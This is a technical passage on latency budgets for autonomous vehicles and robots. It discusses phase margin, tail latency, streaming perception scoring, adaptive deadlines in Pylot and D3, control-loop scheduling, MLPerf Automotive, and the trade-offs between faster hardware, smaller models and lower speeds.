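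| Change to the example | Permitted total (ms) | Left for inference (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 45° of phase margin | 116 | 16 |
| Keep only 30° | 204 | 104 |
| Crossover at 4 rad/s | 109 | 9 |
| Crossover at 2 rad/s | 218 | 118 |
| Control period of 100 ms | 145 | 20 |
| Steering delay of 140 ms, as on the Mercedes-AMG | 145 | None (45 ms short) |

The Mercedes-AMG's steering is so slow that the system would miss the target even with no network delay. The designer would have to install faster steering, predict the car's motion or accept a slower return to the path.

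If inference takes longer than 50 ms, the computer can maintain a 50 ms control period only by pipelining the frames. Otherwise, the period grows with the inference time, and each extra millisecond of inference uses 1.5 ms of the latency budget.

### Rare slow cycles

If only the median cycle meets the budget, half of all cycles exceed it. At 20 commands per second, a limit on the 95th percentile, like the one in TRIAGE, allows an average of one late command per second. A limit on the 99.9th percentile allows an average of one every 50 seconds.

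A single late command usually does little harm. But the error from holding an old command grows faster the longer the system holds it, so several late commands in a row are much worse than the same number spread over an hour.

Slow cycles tend to cluster, because computing time depends on the scene. *D3* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a car running Baidu's Apollo driving software, the 99th percentile of perception time was 3.3 times the mean, partly because the traffic-light detector took longer when more lights were in view. A network with the same ratio would need a mean of 14 ms for 99% of its cycles to finish within 45 ms.

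It may be impossible to guarantee that every control cycle finishes on time. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* explains that caches and other features of modern processors make computing times highly variable, often with a long tail of slow cases. The paper describes safety as a limit on how far the system may deviate from its ideal trajectory. A designer could therefore permit, for example, two late commands in a row after checking that the car stays within that limit.

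### The 100 ms target

A widely used latency target for driving software is 100 ms. *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) justifies this target by arguing that an autonomous car should react faster than a person to be safer, and that a human driver's fastest action takes 100 to 150 ms. The paper adds that the figure agrees with specifications published by Mobileye and Udacity. Its limit covers only the processing from sensor data to driving decision, and applies to the 99th to 99.99th percentile of latency. The system must also produce a new decision at least every 100 ms.

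The comparison with human drivers is loose. Lin and colleagues also cite reaction times of 600 ms for drivers who expect an interruption and 850 ms for those who do not, and say a typical driver takes 1.64 s to begin steering around a hazard. A computer could take several times longer than 100 ms and still react faster than most drivers.

The argument also leaves out the car's speed and steering gains, which determine how much delay the loop can tolerate. In the worked example, 100 ms of processing and a 100 ms control period bring the total delay to 225 ms. That leaves a phase margin of 26°, below the usual minimum of 30°. At 10 m/s with the same gains, the crossover frequency halves and the phase margin rises to 46°.

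Later simulations support the 100 ms figure, but as a budget for the whole loop. The simulated cars in Weng and Yun's experiment and in *SWIFT* drove almost as well with 100 ms of added delay as without it, and that delay was most of the loop's latency. On a real car, the camera and steering can easily raise the total to 200 ms. With that much delay, Weng and Yun's car rarely completed a route.

The Indy race car, and the electric van at low speed, drove with much longer processing times because a fast controller tracked their plans. For a car in town that holds each steering command until the next one arrives, 100 ms is a sensible starting point for the latency budget, but it does not replace a calculation for the particular vehicle.

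### Scoring an output when it arrives

A latency budget isn't enough to choose between a network that takes 40 ms and a less accurate one that takes 20 ms. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) combines accuracy and latency in a single score. Its test plays a recorded video at normal speed. At the time *t* of each frame, the test compares the true positions of all objects with the latest output that the software finished before *t*. If a detector takes 200 ms, the test compares its output with the objects' positions at least 200 ms after the frame it processed.

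The test was applied to object detection in street videos at 30 frames per second. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the detected boxes match the real objects.

| System | Time per image (ms) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, ignoring delay | 700 | 38.0 |
| Same detector, counting delay | 700 | 6.2 |
| Fast detector, images at one-fifth scale | 31 | 6.0 |
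| Best detector without prediction, half scale | 57 | 12.0 |
| Same, choosing when to start | 57 | 13.0 |
| Same, predicting the objects' motion | 57 | 16.7 |
| Three-quarter scale, with prediction | 93 | 17.8 |
| Same approach, unlimited graphics processors | – | 20.3 |

The fast detector kept up with almost every frame but scored no better than one that took 700 ms, because it missed so many objects. A detector with a speed between those two scored best. When the system also predicted each object's motion, a slower and more accurate detector scored best.

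A system that chooses when to start its detector will sometimes wait for a newer image. Suppose the detector takes 57 ms to run and becomes free when the newest image is 30 ms old. If it starts at once, that image will be 87 ms old when the output arrives. If it waits 3 ms for the next frame, the output arrives 3 ms later, but the image is only 57 ms old.

The score can also account for delay in later stages. If planning takes another 50 ms, the test can require the perception software to predict where objects will be 50 ms later. But the test is still open-loop, so a detector with a higher score does not necessarily make a car steer better.

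The best balance also changes during a drive. *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) builds on this work by adapting the perception system's settings to the scene, instead of using those with the best average score.

### Speed and accuracy in a whole driving system

*Pylot* (Gog, Kalra et al., 2021) is an open-source driving system in which researchers can replace one component at a time and measure the effect on the whole drive. It can run in the CARLA simulator and on a real car. In simulation, it holds each command until the simulated clock has advanced by the time the software took to compute it, so a slow component delays the car's reaction as it would on the road.

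They also measured "timely accuracy", which compares a component's output with the world when the component finishes. In a simulated car moving at 20 m/s, they delayed the output of a perfect image-labelling component by 10 ms, and its overlap with the true labels fell from 1 to about 0.75. A perfect pedestrian detector lost half its score with a delay of 35 ms. With a fixed delay of 20 ms, the detector's median score fell from 1.0 at 10 m/s to zero at 40 m/s.

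The effect on driving is smaller than these falls suggest. At 20 m/s, a car travels only 20 cm in 10 ms, and a slightly misplaced box can fail the test but still give the planner enough information to avoid the pedestrian.

In a more direct test, a person stepped out from behind a truck 20 m ahead of the car. The test compared six planner configurations with 99th-percentile computing times from 15 to 760 ms. All received perfect information about the scene, so the results depended only on the planners' speed and quality. Only three configurations avoided a collision at 16 m/s, and faster ones generally did better. But the planner that avoided the most collisions did not give the most comfortable ride, so a slower planner may be preferable when there is no emergency.

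### Deadlines that change with the situation

*D3* describes a system that gives Pylot a new time limit whenever the situation changes:

1. A policy estimates the car's stopping distance from its speed and reaction time. If the car would stop too close to another road user, the policy shortens the deadline for the whole system.
2. The system divides this time among its components.
3. A component with several versions runs the most accurate one that fits. The object detectors in the tests took from 20 to 262 ms.
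4. If a component still misses its deadline, a backup routine supplies a result. A planner, for example, can reuse its last plan from the car's current position while the slower calculation continues.

Pylot missed its overall deadline in 0.6% of cycles when it ran without backup routines. Adding them let it produce a result on time in every cycle, although the result could come from an older plan.

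Gog and colleagues compared four ways of running Pylot on 50 km of difficult simulated driving. When each component ran at a fixed interval long enough for its slowest case, the car had 78 collisions. When components ran as soon as their inputs arrived, it had 36. The best of five fixed deadlines gave 34 collisions, and deadlines that varied gave 25.

The reported 68% reduction is the drop from the first figure to the last. Most of it came from no longer planning every cycle around the worst case. The benefit of changing the deadline is less certain, because if the collisions were independent, a gap as large as the one between 34 and 25 collisions would arise by chance about three times in ten.

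Two staged situations show why the best deadline can change. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a truck and the car had to swerve. In the other, the car had to stop behind a partly hidden motorcycle in a traffic jam. The table gives the speed at impact.

| Deadline | Pedestrian, driving at 12 m/s | Traffic jam, driving at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 125 ms | 5.2 m/s | 9.5 m/s |
| 200 ms | No collision | 7.7 m/s |
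| 250 ms | 4.3 m/s | 6.1 m/s |
| 400 ms | 6.6 m/s | No collision |
| 500 ms | 6.9 m/s | No collision |
| Changing | No collision | No collision |

No fixed deadline worked for both the pedestrian and the motorcycle. The pedestrian came into view only 20 m away, so the car had to decide quickly, but the 125 ms version failed because its less accurate detector did not recognise the person until 12 m away. The motorcycle required an accurate detector that could recognise it from a distance. At 13 m/s, the car with changing deadlines also hit the pedestrian, and at a higher speed (8.7 m/s) than the car with the fixed 200 ms deadline (7.4 m/s).

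*D3* keeps several detectors in memory, and a small onboard computer may not have room for them. Weng and Yun's resolution switching gets a similar effect from a single network that shares nearly all its weights between the two image sizes.

Tests of robot arms now also include time limits. *StreamingWAM* (2026) describes a model that predicts changes in a scene and chooses the arm's movements. The arm's control loop runs 15 times a second, and the model replans in 57.3 ms, within the 66.7 ms available per cycle. Two comparable models need 183 and 369 ms in their standard form. They almost never succeeded at tasks involving motion in early trials, so the team ran them on those tasks with one refinement step instead of ten. The paper attributes its model's advantage to a combination of low latency, prediction and the use of past images.

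### Choosing gains, periods and schedules together

The control period in the worked example was given, but in practice several programs share a processor, so a shorter period for one leaves less time for the others. In *On Task Schedulability in Real-Time Control Systems* (1996), Seto, Lehoczky and colleagues treated this trade-off as an optimisation problem and looked for the task rates that give the best control performance without overloading the processor.

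Suppose a steering loop (crossover at 3 rad/s) and a speed-control loop (crossover at 0.75 rad/s) share a processor. Each needs 30 ms of computing per command, and together they may use 75% of the processor's time. If they run at the same period, that period must be 80 ms. The sum of their phase lags is smallest when each period is proportional to the square root of computing time divided by crossover frequency, which gives 60 ms for steering and 120 ms for speed. Half the steering period falls from 40 to 30 ms, which frees 10 ms of the steering loop's latency budget, while the speed loop loses only 0.9° of phase margin.

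The order in which the programs run also affects the delay. If the speed program has just started when a new image arrives, the steering program may wait up to 30 ms, three times the delay saved by choosing better periods. Letting the steering program interrupt the speed program removes this wait but adds jitter to the speed loop.

The schedule determines the shortest and longest latency of each loop, and Cervin and colleagues' jitter margin shows whether the controller is guaranteed to stay stable between them. If it isn't, the designer can lower the gain, change the periods or give the loop a higher priority, and then check all the loops again. Xu, Cervin and Årzén shorten this process by including the jitter margin in the controller design.

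Designing for the worst-case delay works best when the longest computing time is known and not much longer than usual. If a neural network is occasionally much slower, a guarantee for the worst case can require such low controller gains or such long control periods that the car drives worse the rest of the time.

### What MLPerf Automotive measures

Carmakers usually choose a computer before the driving software is finished, so they need a way to compare chips. The industry groups MLCommons and AVCC developed MLPerf Automotive, a public benchmark for comparing them. MLCommons describes it as a tool for carmakers to use when requesting information and price quotations.

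*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of a benchmark that measures how long a computer takes to run three perception networks. One detects objects in a single image, one labels every pixel, and one locates objects in three dimensions from six camera images. Faster but less accurate versions of a network must keep at least 99% or 99.9% of the original accuracy, depending on the network.

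The score is the 99.9th percentile of latency. In one mode, each image arrives as soon as the computer has finished the last. In the other, images arrive at a fixed rate of 12 or 15 per second. MLCommons' results page lists 100,000 queries for this second mode. A stricter percentile would need more queries, and Shojaei and colleagues wanted companies to be able to finish a round in about a day. The score doesn't limit how slow the slowest 0.1% of images can be, and at 15 images per second that is one image every 67 s on average.

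The benchmark covers only a small part of a latency budget. It does not include the camera, planning, control or steering, and it involves no driving. It also does not measure how much a network slows down, as ReCogDrive did on the electric van, when it shares the computer with sensors and other programs. The first version leaves out power consumption and end-to-end driving networks, both of which Shojaei and colleagues plan to add.

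Few companies have used it so far. The first round, in July 2025, had nine submissions from two organisations. Only one used the fixed image rate, and none came from a computer that met the safety requirements for production cars.

### Smaller model, faster computer, lower speed or two models

Researchers disagree about what to change when inference doesn't fit the budget. Lin and colleagues argue for faster hardware. On a server with 16 processor cores, each of the three main steps of their driving system took more than 100 ms, and graphics processors cut the tail latency by a factor of 169. Li, Wang and Ramanan found a much smaller benefit. Unlimited graphics processors raised their score only from 17.8 to 20.3, but their system already ran on a graphics processor, so the two results are compatible.

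Faster hardware is the better choice when the vehicle needs the large model's accuracy and inference takes up most of the latency, as it did for DriveVA on the electric van. Extra processors that work on different frames don't help much, because they raise the command rate without shortening the latency. The main drawbacks of faster hardware are its price and power use. Lin and colleagues estimated that a computer with three graphics processors would reduce an electric car's range by 6%, or by 11.5% with cooling and map storage. A car may also stay on the road for 9 to 23 years, so its computer may have to run later, larger models.

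Shrinking the model costs less and saves power, so it is the better choice when the smaller model still recognises everything it needs to in time. Lowering numerical precision is a good first step because it can make a network faster with little loss of accuracy. Combined scores, like the one for DeepPicarMicro, can help in choosing among candidates, but a network can score well and still be too inaccurate to drive.

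An example in *D3* shows how the choice of detector depends on speed. A fast detector recognises a pedestrian from 40 m away and an accurate one from 72 m. At 7 m/s, the car needs 7.7 m to stop with the fast detector and 11.1 m with the accurate one, so it can stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out 10 m ahead only with the fast detector. At 17 m/s, it needs 43 m with the fast detector, which is more than that detector's range, and about 52 m with the accurate one, which is well within range.

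Driving slower requires no new hardware or training. If the car in the worked example slows from 20 to 10 m/s and keeps its steering gains, the permitted delay doubles to 291 ms. The time left for inference rises from 45 to 191 ms with pipelining, or to 144 ms without it. Slowing down suits delivery robots, shuttles, cars in car parks, and any car whose computer is temporarily overloaded. It is a poor option on motorways, where a car much slower than the traffic around it is a hazard. It also doesn't reduce how far other road users move during the delay, so a cyclist crossing the road at 5 m/s still moves 2.5 m in half a second.

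Running a large model beside a fast one, as in *SWIFT* and on the walking robot, works best when the difficult questions have answers that change slowly, such as which route to take or what a road sign means. The fast model must be able to recognise any danger that could require a reaction before the large model finishes. Developers must also train the fast model to use old guidance from the large one. Running both models leaves less memory and power for each.
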